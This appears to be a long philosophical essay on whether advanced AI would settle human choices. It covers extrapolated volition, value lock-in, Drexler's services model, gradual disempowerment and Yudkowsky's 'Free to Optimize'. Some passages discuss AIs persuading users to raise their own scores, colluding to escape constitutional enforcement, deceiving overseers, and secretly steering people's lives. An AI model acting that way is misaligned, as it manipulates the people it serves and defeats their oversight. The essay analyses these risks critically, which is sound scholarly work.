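Chang compares Mozart and Michelangelo as creative artists. Neither seems better, and they aren't exactly equal, because a slightly better Mozart would not clearly be better than Michelangelo. She argues that they are still comparable. Mozart was certainly better than some terrible sculptor, and one can imagine improving that sculptor in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that one small step would make a comparison impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par.

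The philosopher John Broome suggests instead that the word "better" is vague. There may be no definite answer to which artist is better, much as there is none to exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. This does little to support the path claim, because if "best" has no sharp boundary, an AI that picked one course would be settling a question that human values leave indeterminate.

Chang also thinks that people can create reasons by committing themselves. A woman may at first have no more reason to marry one man than another, but once she commits herself to one of them, she has a reason to look after him in particular. Chang holds that a commitment can create a reason only when a person's other reasons don't settle the choice, so people can't give themselves a reason to do just anything.

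An AI might predict that Ruth will commit herself to the boatyard and conclude that the boatyard is best for her. But if it could just as easily get her to commit herself to the hospital, the hospital would be best by the same reasoning. So the AI can't use the values she would have after choosing to decide which choice to bring about.

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a related problem with what she calls transformative experiences, such as having a child. A person cannot know beforehand what such an experience will be like for them, and it may change what they care about most. An AI could reduce this ignorance by predicting how Ruth would feel. But suppose it predicts that she would be glad of her choice whether or not she had a child. Ruth may have no view now about which of those two people to become. Even with all the facts, the AI would still have to ask her, and she could answer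 only by making a decision.

### Computing an answer and living it

Even if these objections fail and everyone's reflection would lead to the same conclusions, computing those conclusions is different from people reaching them. Yudkowsky doubted that there was one grand theory of morality to discover, and wrote that "we shall have to find the answer the hard way, by making the decision". CEV was meant to extrapolate this effort. The AI might correctly predict that Ruth would forgive her brother after a year of arguing with him. But if it altered her mind so that she forgave him tomorrow, she would not have gone through the year of arguing that would have made the forgiveness her own.

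A defender of the path claim can accept this without giving up the claim. If people value working things out for themselves, W includes that too, and it is best for the AI to let them. The AI could then know where humanity was going and still have good reason not to take it there directly.

Carlsmith further argues that people may reject the answer even if every ideal version of them would give it. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thought the friend could simply refuse to follow such a self. He treats ideal selves as possible advisers without final authority, and what a person would want under ideal conditions as one more fact for them to respond to. The refusal might itself be predictable and so belong in F, but even then the friend's decision would fix the path, not the values from which the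 AI had extrapolated.

### The conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis imagined that science would one day allow a single generation to make its descendants whatever it pleased. He called the few people who would use this power "conditioners". Later generations might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would have decided in advance how those generations would use them. Lewis thought that what people call humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others, particularly of earlier generations over later ones.

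Lewis did not object to teaching values as such. In his example, a Roman father tells his son that it is noble to die for one's country. If the father believes it, he is passing on a standard that binds him too, as old birds teach young birds to fly. If he doesn't believe it but finds the belief useful, he is treating his son as a poultry-keeper treats chickens. Lewis argued that only belief in an objective moral law that binds both rulers and ruled allows anyone to shape other people's values without being a tyrant.

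In an essay on the book, Carlsmith finds the programmers of CEV "noticeably reminiscent" of the conditioners, but he thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. Under it, any parent who rejects objective morality and teaches a child to share would be a tyrant. Parents can't avoid this by consulting the child's own values, because a young child has few settled ones. Carlsmith describes a child as something between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent. He thinks adults are also partly clay, and that friends, lovers and artists shape one another all the time.

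Carlsmith also distinguishes creating a person from altering one. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who would care only about paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy and beauty. Choosing Bob is not like breaking into Alice's house while she sleeps and changing her brain, and Bob is glad to exist. He admits that this distinction does not resolve every worry about tyranny.

If people's present values only partly determine how they will develop, an AI can't discover their whole future by examining them. It also can't easily avoid shaping them if it teaches their children or answers their questions. Carlsmith's defence of ordinary influence is convincing for parents, because their children also hear other ideas from teachers, friends and neighbours, but it is weaker for a singleton, which could arrange what those people said as well. The distinction between creating and altering people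 doesn't reassure people who are already alive.

### Lock-in and keeping the future open

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) examines how power over future values could last. It uses Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman's definition of lock-in. Values become locked in worldwide at a certain time if powerful actors might have adopted many different values before then, but afterwards hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it. Values can still change within that set. The Pólya urn gradually locks in in this sense. At the start, the final share of red could be anything, but once the urn holds fifty balls of each colour, red has about a 95% chance of ending up between 40% and 60%.

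Advanced AI would let people lock values in deliberately. A dominant government could train an AI to enforce a constitution and give it control of the police and the army. The government could store copies of the AI in many places and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. A ruler who could design new citizens to approve of the regime would not need to spy on them. People might also lock in their own values. For example, a believer might alter his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith.

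A government might need only a short period of control to begin with. If it could be fairly sure of ruling for ten years, it might use that time to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. The essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

No regime has yet managed to stop change, which gives some reason for doubt. The essay replies that rulers have lost control because they died, made mistakes, or faced unexpected rivals and inventions, and that technology could remove most of these causes. Unpredictable change can still come to an end, as a roulette ball comes to rest. The essay estimates, as a personal judgement, that the variance in how good the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

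If human values don't yet fix a path, there is a case for preventing anyone from fixing one early. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* discusses rules for outer space as one way to keep options open. A country or company that seized unowned resources in the solar system might gain a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun and turn a temporary lead into a permanent one.

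But someone would have to enforce such openness, and enforcing it could also lead to lock-in. The essay on path-dependence warns that a worldwide commitment to a few minimal moral norms might grow into a much more extensive one. It also explains why people in power may not want to leave the future open. A liberal government that does so risks fascists one day controlling it. Whether to accept that risk is a question about values, and if people would still disagree about it after reflection, an AI could not find the answer in W.

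## The view that AI works alongside human activity

The argument from policies and the claim that human values fix the path both rest on the assumption that there will be one AI with one ranking of outcomes. Some people reject this assumption. They expect AI to be one participant in human affairs among many, or a large collection of tools that people use. On this view, nothing ranks whole futures and picks the best one, so there is little reason to think AI would settle every choice.

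This view has three versions. In the first, many services, each limited to a task, replace the single agent. In the second, AIs have their own aims but are subject to the same constitution as people. In the third, AI is a technology that spreads through companies, hospitals and governments at the speed those institutions allow.

### Many services in place of one agent

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI need not be an agent. He described it as a growing set of services, each a system that performs some kind of task for somebody, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part. A complete set could do everything people expect of a superintelligence, and it would include the service of developing new services.

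Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces another text, and then stops. It might translate better if it knew more psychology, history and chemistry than any human, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Training it harder would make it narrower, because any computation it used for something else would be wasted. Drexler compared this to vehicle design, where no single vehicle can both carry a busload of passengers and set a land speed record.

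Drexler gave a similar account of how AI could improve itself. He expected developers to automate research one task at a time, rather than build the single system that people often imagine rewriting its own code. Some systems would propose designs, others would test them, and others would collect reports from users. The technology as a whole would improve, perhaps very fast, without any system having to modify itself.

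If AI develops like this, no system does the ranking and maximising that the argument from policies requires. Suppose Ruth uses one service to find out what accountants earn, another to plan her visit to the boatyard, and a third to check the contract. All three affect what she does, but none compares the future in which she leaves the hospital with the one in which she stays, so they help cause her choice but don't select it.

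Drexler rejected the objection that the services together amount to one big agent. The objection draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which holds that anything whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some function. Drexler answered that the theorem's conditions are easy to meet, since even a system that never acts, or acts only once, satisfies them. A group of consistent agents also need not behave like one consistent agent, because there is no standard way to combine their rankings and they may compete in ways that leave them all worse off. A client who distrusts one service can also consult its rival, which would be impossible if the two were really a single agent.

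Advice is a harder case, because an adviser is supposed to influence people. Suppose that leaving the hospital would score 70 for Ruth and staying would score 64. If a neutral message gives even odds that she leaves, the average result is 67. If a more emotional message raises the odds to 90%, the average is 69.4. Developers who reward the system for good results therefore reward it for persuading Ruth to leave. Drexler proposed that the system instead predict how each option would turn out if she took it, and that its own score ignore how likely she is to take it. It would report 70 and 64, and persuading her would not raise its score. He admitted that competition might still favour advisers whose messages people find appealing.

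Drexler also expected people to keep making the large decisions. People will hand control to machines where speed matters, as in guiding a missile or trading shares, because they lose if they don't. But strategy can be made slowly. American governments have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for a response within minutes. A system able to make an excellent strategic decision could instead offer a person several excellent options, so senior officials would have little reason to give up the choice.

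One problem is that someone may combine the services into an agent. An investor who doesn't care where their money comes from would find it useful to have a system that pursues profit across every kind of task. Drexler acknowledged that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, that agent-like behaviour might emerge from services interacting, and that people would probably build general agents unless someone actively stopped them.

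The objection has grown stronger since then. Drexler had imagined specialised systems for specialised tasks, but a single large language model can translate, write code and give medical answers. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, his 2023 review of the report, he conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be too complicated to be worth building. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and likely to be developed. He noted that language models have no goals to begin with but can readily play the part of a system that has them, and that a model that does this well enough becomes such a system.

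His remaining defence is that general ability makes specialised roles easier to fill, since developers can adapt one model to many narrow jobs. He also expected dangerous agents to appear in a world that already had superintelligent services for advice and security, so no agent would have an overwhelming advantage. This hope is reasonable if the services come first, but Ruth's freedom would then depend on how well the security services worked and who gave them orders.

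The case against building agents is also political. In *The Value Alignment Problem*, Bruiger (2021) argued that people who build an autonomous agent and then try to align it are replacing a social project with a technical one. They have to settle in software whose values count, which people have always disputed. Bruiger would prefer limited tools and more effort on the dispute itself. He worried less about tools because he thought only something like an organism, which maintains its own existence, has goals of its own. That seems too reassuring, because a system told to maximise profit can do a lot of damage without being anything like an organism.

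### People and AIs under a constitution

In the constitutional version, some AIs will be agents, and the proposal depends on none of them being dominant. In one form of the proposal, the constitution gives humans equal power over one another and over the AIs, while the AIs have power only over each other. People and AIs then cooperate and compete within those rules. Supporters tend to think that CEV assumes too much agreement, and that people want different things and need a fair way to deal with conflict.

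Game theory offers some methods. One is the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It looks at what each party would have if the talks failed, and picks the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback. Suppose Ruth's work is worth £50,000 a year to the boatyard, the hospital pays her £40,000, and both sides care only about money. The solution is the salary s that maximises

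(s − 40,000) × (50,000 − s)

which is £45,000. If Ruth counted her gains in pence, the product would be a hundred times larger but the best salary would be the same. So nobody has to decide whether her satisfaction matters more than the boat builder's, which a ranking of outcomes for all humanity would have to do.

The result depends heavily on Ruth's fallback, though, which is what she keeps if she says no. If the hospital had been paying her £30,000, the same method would give her £40,000 at the boatyard. An AI that could lower people's fallbacks could therefore change every bargain without taking part in any of them. To protect human choice, a constitution would have to protect those fallbacks.

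A constitution for AIs would also need an enforcer, and this is the main objection to the idea. If some agency can overpower every AI that breaks the rules, it is a singleton, and the questions about what it selects arise again. If no agency can, the constitution lasts only until one AI is strong enough to ignore it. The AIs might also stop competing. Two AIs wasting resources on a conflict both have a reason to agree on a common plan, and if they did, people would face something much like a single agent.

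Defenders can reply that present constitutions don't rely on one supreme enforcer either. Courts, police forces and legislatures check each other, and several AIs could do the same. Drexler thought collusion among AIs would be easy to disrupt if they had different knowledge and roles, if some competed to find flaws in others' proposals, and if they kept no memory of earlier dealings. These conditions are easy to impose on AI services, but an AI that bargains as a member of society will usually remember whom it has dealt with. This defence therefore applies less to AIs that are more like citizens.

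Drexler's own answer was a well-equipped security system that could have an arbitrarily large advantage in resources over any threat. Human and artificial persons could then live side by side under laws that restricted them as little as possible. This arrangement comes very close to a singleton, but it still fits this version because people would choose the strategy the system followed. Much therefore depends on whether they could refuse its advice in practice.

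In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) want people and AIs to work out shared values as well as shared rules. They think imposing human values on a superintelligence is not enough. In their plan, automated checks would find where an AI's values differ from people's, and humans would make the final decision about corrections. The AI would also have enough self-awareness and empathy to behave well without supervision. Human values would adapt too, as people and AIs lived together.

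Giving people the last word is hard to reconcile with letting their values change alongside AI. A person whose values have been changing for years in the company of a far more capable AI may approve something she would once have refused. Zeng and colleagues recognise part of the danger, pointing out that an AI with a good understanding of other minds could use it to deceive the people who oversee it.

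### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put forward the institutional version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that its largest effects will take decades. They still consider AI important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

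On this view, a technology takes effect in four stages that people tend to treat as one. Researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people and organisations start using the products, and finally they reorganise their work around them. Progress in the first stage can be very fast without the later stages speeding up much. For example, factory owners who bought electric motors gained little at first because they put them in buildings laid out for steam. It took roughly forty years and a new kind of factory for most of the benefit to arrive.

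Adoption is slowest where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that performed well in its developer's tests. In hospitals it missed about two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms, partly because it used information such as whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Experiences like this make hospitals careful, and Ruth's employer would be careful too. Software might be able to do her job years before an auditor would accept accounts that no person had signed.

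They also dispute that an intelligent system will necessarily be powerful. A system can act only through what people connect it to, and people usually give important work to systems that have proved reliable in less important work. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it has done it, as AI takes over more tasks. If that is right, the people in Ruth's world would supervise AI, whereas the argument from policies implies that AI would direct them.

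Institutions may adopt AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies, however. Electrification required new buildings, whereas an AI product can reach hundreds of millions of people through the phones they already own. A capable AI could also do much of the reorganising itself, including the retraining, the paperwork and the safety tests. Firms may also adopt AI before they have reliable evidence, because waiting could lose them customers to competitors.

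Narayanan and Kapoor reply that safety rules tend to be strictest where the stakes are highest, and that some knowledge comes only from using a system in real conditions, however clever it is. But in late 2025 they wrote a joint essay with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research produces superintelligence within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed a strong form of general AI in the near future. *AI as Normal Technology* therefore mostly gives reasons to doubt that the world of the Friendly AI argument will arrive soon, and much less guidance about human choice if it does.

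### Losing influence when nobody takes control

Human choice may not be safe in all of these versions, even though none involves a single AI that steers everything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if no AI ever tried to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by noting that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or refusing to buy things. They think a more important reason is that these systems can't run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. It will end if AI can do the work and the thinking more cheaply.

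Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and wages have stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and she has the money because other people want her work. If AI replaces human labour, her income falls, and companies have less reason to make what she wants. This can happen without any company intending it, because a company that keeps people in charge of its investments falls behind one that lets AI decide in seconds. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary.

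States depend on their citizens for taxes, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which live on oil money and have less need to listen to their people. If machines also did the policing, a government could survive with little consent from anyone.

Culture depends on people too, because an idea needs someone to hold it. An ideology that ruined its followers would eventually disappear with them. AIs could spread ideas without this limit. A small early example is Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. The character spread because models could easily reproduce it, and a few lines of prompting could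 then make other companies' models behave similarly.

Using one system to repair another is a natural remedy that can make matters worse. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy coffee again, but they now depend for their living on a state that no longer depends on their work. Meanwhile, companies with growing profits would use some of the money to influence the government and public opinion.

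Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people are richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. Those who think depending on a stronger power is itself a loss of freedom would object even to the milder outcome. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford basic necessities.

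The boatyard never makes Ruth an offer, because neither it nor the hospital needs an accountant. No AI has compared her two futures or ranked any outcomes. Total determination is false in this world, but Ruth loses the choice she would have had. She can still decide whether to forgive her brother. However, there are fewer choices that other people have a reason to notice, and choices of that kind include most of those by which a society governs itself.

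### How strong the case for gradual disempowerment is

Critics have questioned how this would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies an assumption shared by gradual scenarios, including this one, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption needs more defence than it usually gets, because AI depends on chip factories, power stations and steady investment. Mass unemployment could cut spending, bring down governments and stop much of that investment. Such a crisis might be terrible, but it would also give people a chance to change course while they still had some power.

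The comparison with oil states also gives mixed evidence. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one while earning a great deal from it. This suggests that good institutions can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens, which helped to create them. It doesn't show how long they would last if the state needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their labour.

Drexler's expectation that leaders will keep strategic decisions is a more direct challenge. Kulveit and colleagues grant that politicians may still formally make decisions, but expect them to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. The two sides could agree on every observable fact and still disagree about who was deciding. A minister who picks from her civil servants' wide and honest list of options is plainly making a decision, but if the list has two options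 and she can't judge either, whoever wrote it has made most of the decision.

In practice, the outcome may depend on how quickly decisions have to be made. Drexler accepted that people will hand over decisions that have to be fast. If AI speeds up markets, diplomacy and war, strategic decisions will become urgent, and his argument will apply to fewer of them each year.

Better alignment of individual AIs would help less than one might expect, because each AI could do exactly what its owner asked while the combined result suited nobody, just as nobody gets a better view when a whole audience stands up. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight for critical ones, and giving each person an AI delegate to argue for their interests. They regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs,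 the harder people will try to get round it. They say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Automating research at the AI companies

The AI companies' own research may offer an early test of these views. In October 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A full researcher, unlike an intern, helps choose which tasks to work on.

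The amount of research AI does would not by itself determine who is in charge. An AI could lead a quarter of the projects while people made every important choice, or people could approve priorities that an AI had largely suggested.

If a company handed most of its research to AI within a few years, that would be hard to reconcile with the idea that organisations always adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that an AI company is a special case, because it builds the tool, uses it on familiar work, and doesn't have to persuade a hospital or an auditor. An automated intern would fit Drexler's division of labour, in which machines carry out tasks and people choose the direction. It would also fit an early stage of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since they expect people to keep making the formal decisions long after AI has taken over most of the work behind them. To tell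 which is happening, an outsider would need to know how often the people in charge reject the AI's proposals, and whether the work then goes the way they chose.

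## The view that AI sets the rules and leaves the choices to people

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky assumed that an AI could overrule everyone else, whereas people who expect AI to work alongside human activity have to assume that none could. He considered how such an AI might help people without taking over their lives, and proposed that it should give the world better rules, keep them stable and simple enough for people to understand, and otherwise not meddle.

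### Why courts follow precedent

Yudkowsky began with *stare decisis*, the legal principle that courts follow earlier decisions. During his Orthodox Jewish education, he had resented the idea that medieval rabbis would always be wiser than modern ones, and he took the principle for the same kind of respect for the past. He reasoned that later judges should know more than earlier ones, and that nobody wants engineers to treat old designs as binding.

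He changed his mind when he learned the usual justification, that people need to know what the courts will do. Ruth can sign a contract with the boatyard with some confidence only if she knows what will happen if either side breaks it. If judges looked for the best possible result in each case, she would have to guess. On this account, the law exists to provide a predictable environment in which people can pursue their own ends, not to make the world perfect. A commenter pointed out that the economist Friedrich Hayek had already made this case for predictable law.

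Another commenter thought that precedent also makes judges fairer. Suppose a good person drives carelessly and hits a loathsome person who was doing nothing wrong. A judge may want to spare the good driver, but if the decision will bind later courts, the judge has a reason to think about careless driving in general. A similar restraint would matter for an AI, because a rule that applies to everyone is hard to use to arrange one person's life.

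The drawback is that a predictable system keeps repeating its mistakes. One reader thought this made it absurd to call the courts a justice system.

### Two ways in which help can harm

Yudkowsky holds that people live by their own strength when they steer their own futures and can grasp some of the connection between what they do and what happens. A helper steers someone's future in roughly the direction that person is already steering it. Human helpers leave people plenty of room to steer for themselves because they can't predict or control enough to do otherwise. Even parents, who may be much cleverer than their children, can't manage them in fine detail, but a superintelligence could.

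Help can do harm if it stops a person's choices from affecting what happens. If an AI made sure that a hospital's accounts balanced whatever the accountant typed, she would still have a job and a salary, but her skill would make no difference.

Help can also do harm by removing the need to try. Yudkowsky's example is a child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, who still has things to do but doesn't need to do much. He added that some children cope well with this and others don't. The harm comes from expecting help, so it can occur even if the help never arrives.

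An AI might therefore hide its intentions, saying that it won't rescue anyone but doing so when things go badly. Yudkowsky remarked that this hadn't worked well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the American central bank. A superintelligence might deceive people more successfully, but he thought people could reasonably object to the deception itself. They want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do, as they want a lover who is a real person and not a convincing puppet. This rules out an AI that gives people the experience of deciding while it settles the results. He also considered altering people so that expecting rescue no longer made them relax, but he preferred to try changing their surroundings first.

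### The $250 gift

Suppose an AI predicts that someone will earn $999,750 if left alone. Its goal is for this person to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives them $250, and they earn the rest.

Yudkowsky used a dialogue to examine how much of this the person achieved. A defender of the gift says the person made 99.975% of the money. A critic asks what would have happened if the person had done nothing. The AI would have foreseen that too and given the person the whole $1,000,000, so the person would have had a million dollars either way.

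The critic would rather have an AI that gives $1,000,000 flat, whatever the person is going to do.

| | Total after working | Total after idling | Difference made by working |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| AI tops up the total to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| AI gives $1,000,000 flat | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The flat gift of $1,000,000 is 4,000 times larger than the $250, yet work makes as much difference under it as it would with no AI, because every dollar a person earns still adds a dollar to their total. If the AI instead tops people up to $1,000,000, anyone who earns less than that ends up with the same total. Someone who would have earned $400,000 gets $600,000 from the AI, and someone who would have earned $500,000 gets $500,000. Only earnings above $1,000,000 would make a difference.

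Welfare systems face the same problem. If a government tops up incomes to a minimum, a poor person who earns another pound loses a pound of benefit. One commenter suggested an unconditional income, which would let them keep the pound. Another commenter wanted fixed rules about who gets how much, rather than a well-meaning official deciding whether more money would make him lazy.

However, the flat gift addresses only one of Yudkowsky's two harms. It preserves the link between work and money, but someone with a guaranteed million may see little reason to work. With a secret top-up, by contrast, the person would keep trying without knowing that the effort made no difference to the total.

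One reader objected that even with the top-up, a person's future depends heavily on their choice, because working leads to a career and idling leads to an idle life, and only the bank balance is the same. This is fair when only money is involved. If an AI topped up Ruth's salary, she could still choose between boats and hospital accounts, and her days would be very different depending on which she chose. The critic's complaint becomes serious when the AI evens out everything she cares about, so that she ends up just as skilled, loved and interested in her work whatever she does.

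### Newcomb's problem

The defender of the $250 gift can reply that the result did depend on the person's work. The AI handed over the money and left, and if the person had then stopped working, they would have had $250 instead of a million.

The defender imagines less work and the same gift, while the critic imagines the gift changing too, because the AI would have predicted the idleness. People disagree similarly about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in an open box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in a closed one. A player may take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor has put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take just that box. Some people would take both, because the predictor has already filled the boxes and the open one adds $1,000. Others would take only the closed box, because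 players who do that almost always get the million.

The critic in Yudkowsky's dialogue takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In both that problem and the AI case, the predictor acts on a prediction of the person's choice before the person makes it, and the critic thinks the predicted choice influences what the predictor does. The critic therefore reasons, "if I had been going to do nothing, the AI would have given me a million", and concludes that the work made no difference to the total.

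The defender then describes an AI that hands over $1,000,000 because it wants the person to end up with exactly $1,999,750. This AI does the same thing as the flat-gift AI and leaves the person with the same amount, but the critic still objects to it. The critic's preferences therefore seem to depend on the AI's reasoning as well as on its actions and their results. This looks odd in someone who takes one box, since the usual reason for taking one box is that it works.

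The critic accepts this conclusion. If an AI cured cancer, it wouldn't matter how it did so or who got the credit. But people want to live their lives as well as get good results, and a person may wish "not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent". A Friendly AI would have to respect that wish even if the wish depended on how the AI reached its decisions. Yudkowsky agreed, and thought this wish was an important part of human morality.

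A commenter put it more simply, saying that what matters is what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less hard. Another reader added that the results should differ in proportion to the effort. The AI that targets exactly $1,999,750 would have made up any shortfall, whereas the flat-gift AI would not. This explains the critic's verdicts without requiring anyone to care about a machine's inner workings for their own sake. People can also check whether the AI gives more to those who do less.

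The law already takes some facts of this kind seriously. In another commenter's example, a man secretly sets up a machine that will shoot a voter if she votes the wrong way. She happens to vote the way he wants, so the machine does nothing. He has presumably still committed a crime, although philosophers disagree about whether the device makes her vote less free.

### A world with better rules

Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could help people by improving the rules of their world, which they could then learn and use to shape their futures together. He thought that if anything resembling a god existed, people would pray to it, since they pray even when there is no god. But they don't ask gravity to make an exception for their aeroplane, because they understand that it doesn't adapt to individuals. They learn how it works and use it for their own purposes. He had not thought of a form of help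 "less poisonous to human beings", though he admitted that he was only human. He regarded the proposal as a minimum, and thought that anyone who rejected it should have an alternative at least as good.

Yudkowsky did not list the rules. One commenter suggested that the rules should deal with accidental death, illness, unwanted suffering, injustice and asteroids, and leave people to have fun. Under such rules, whether Ruth became good with boats would still depend on her.

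Shortly before, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky had imagined that the AI would disappear once people no longer needed it. He described himself as strongly individualistic and wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf.

Refusing to meddle can mean letting people die. Suppose the rules prevent disease but not drowning, and Ruth's brother is about to sail into a storm that the AI foresees will kill him. If the AI calms the sea for him, other sailors will hope for the same and start pleading with it to change the weather. If it doesn't, he will die when it could easily have saved him. A general rule that nobody drowns would avoid this dilemma, but it would change what sailing is, and the AI would face the same dilemma with the next danger the rules didn't cover.

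### Choosing rules with foresight

If the AI knows what each person would do under each set of rules, it seems to choose the results when it chooses the rules. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought the AI would still determine people's actions unless it made the world so simple that people could steer it better than the AI.

However, choosing rules gives anyone only limited control over what individuals do. Suppose the rules contain ten details that the AI could settle either way, which makes 1,024 possible versions. Suppose also that the details affect people so indirectly that whether a given person changes jobs under each version is like a separate coin toss. If the AI has decided whether each of ten particular people should change jobs, any one version has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing all ten decisions, so the AI has about a 63% chance of finding at least one version that does.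 With twenty people, its chance falls to about one in a thousand. To restore the original odds, it would need about a million versions, which means ten more details.

On these assumptions, the AI needs roughly one adjustable detail for each yes-or-no choice it settles. Billions of people make many choices every day, and rules short enough for anyone to learn can't contain that many details. The AI would also have to avoid hiding details in the rules, for example in a tax rate with a million decimal places. Simple rules would therefore prevent the AI from determining every choice, even if it predicted everyone perfectly and tried to settle everything, provided it made the rules once and kept to them.

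This protects most choices, but not necessarily the important ones. The AI could use the few details it had to decide who would lead the largest countries. It could also steer whole populations, for example by taxing cigarettes. What happens to Ruth under simple rules depends on whether the AI has any reason to use one of those details on her.

The AI might have a reason not to use the rules to steer people's choices. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong post about life under superintelligence, points out that not coercing people can be one of an AI's aims. People would then keep some autonomy because they already existed, whether or not they were the best thing the AI could have made. An AI with this aim could foresee Ruth's choice under every version of the rules and give it no weight when picking which version to use.

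### Deliberate ignorance

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the critic would have accepted the $250 gift from an AI that had predicted the outcome in less detail. This suggests that an AI could protect people's choices by deliberately not predicting them. It might calculate that 3% of accountants would change jobs each year under one set of rules and 4% under another, without working out whether Ruth would be one of them. Then it couldn't choose the rules in order to keep her at the hospital.

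This doesn't break Yudkowsky's rule against designs that depend on limited intelligence, because the AI could predict Ruth but has a reason not to. A more intelligent version with the same values would have the same reason.

Ignorance would not be enough by itself, though. An AI that predicted nothing could wait until the end of the year and top up someone's earnings to $1,000,000, so work would again add nothing to the total. And the flat-gift AI could know exactly what the person would earn without doing any harm, as long as the gift stayed the same. When an AI helps individuals, whether its help adjusts to what they do matters more than whether it can predict them. Ignorance matters more when the AI sets rules in advance, because a prediction about Ruth is then the only way her particular choice could affect its decision.

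It would also be hard for the AI to remain ignorant of what people were likely to choose. By treating their illnesses, answering their questions and stopping them from building weapons, it would learn a great deal about them, which would also help it predict their careers. It would have to avoid using what it learned for one purpose when making decisions about another.

Some people would suffer because the AI had not checked how its rules would affect them. A safety rule might save thousands of lives but kill one particular man through a strange chain of events. Few people would blame a human legislator who couldn't have foreseen his death, but his family might well blame an AI that could have foreseen it and chose not to. The AI could answer that it would have had to examine everyone's future to save him, but they might think it should have done so.

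### Whether people could understand the rules

Good rules might be too complicated for anyone to use. A commenter argued that the improvements people want depend on everyday ideas, such as harm and consent, that have no simple definition in terms of physics. Applying these ideas would take intelligence, so people would in effect live under the control of an alien mind, though a fairly friendly one. The commenter thought it might be better for the AI to seem like a person, at least at first, because people are good at predicting other people.

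Yudkowsky replied that rules can be simple for humans without being simple in general. A judge reasons in a very complicated way, but other people can often predict the verdict by thinking in a similar way. Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, are far simpler in an absolute sense but much harder for most people. He added that people wouldn't have to understand how the AI arrived at its rules, as long as they could understand the rules themselves.

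Existing law shows how difficult this is. Yudkowsky thought modern legal systems failed his test because nobody can know all the regulations. He suggested that a person should be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. One commenter proposed a tax code of about a page. Others replied that defining income or a charity would take much more than that, and that a single popular American tax credit takes up several pages. Another argued that law can't be both unambiguous and understandable to ordinary people, because simple language leaves doubtful cases that somebody has to interpret.

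An AI would have an advantage over a parliament here, because people can learn a rule by living with it, as children learn to catch a ball without reading about gravity. If the AI's rule against serious accidents treated similar cases alike, people would soon get a feel for what it allowed, even if a full written version ran to thousands of pages. Unusual cases would still surprise them, and in those cases they would be dealing with the AI's judgement rather than anything like a law of nature.

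### Fundamental choices

Even if everyone understood the rules, people who want a say in them would not be satisfied. One reader told Yudkowsky that he wanted fundamental choices, "not choices within a scheme the FAI [Friendly AI] dreams up". He asked whether the AI would let him kill himself or harm others. He expected to lose all motivation to work if he knew the AI had made life easier, though he also wanted to be able to drop out now and then to rest.

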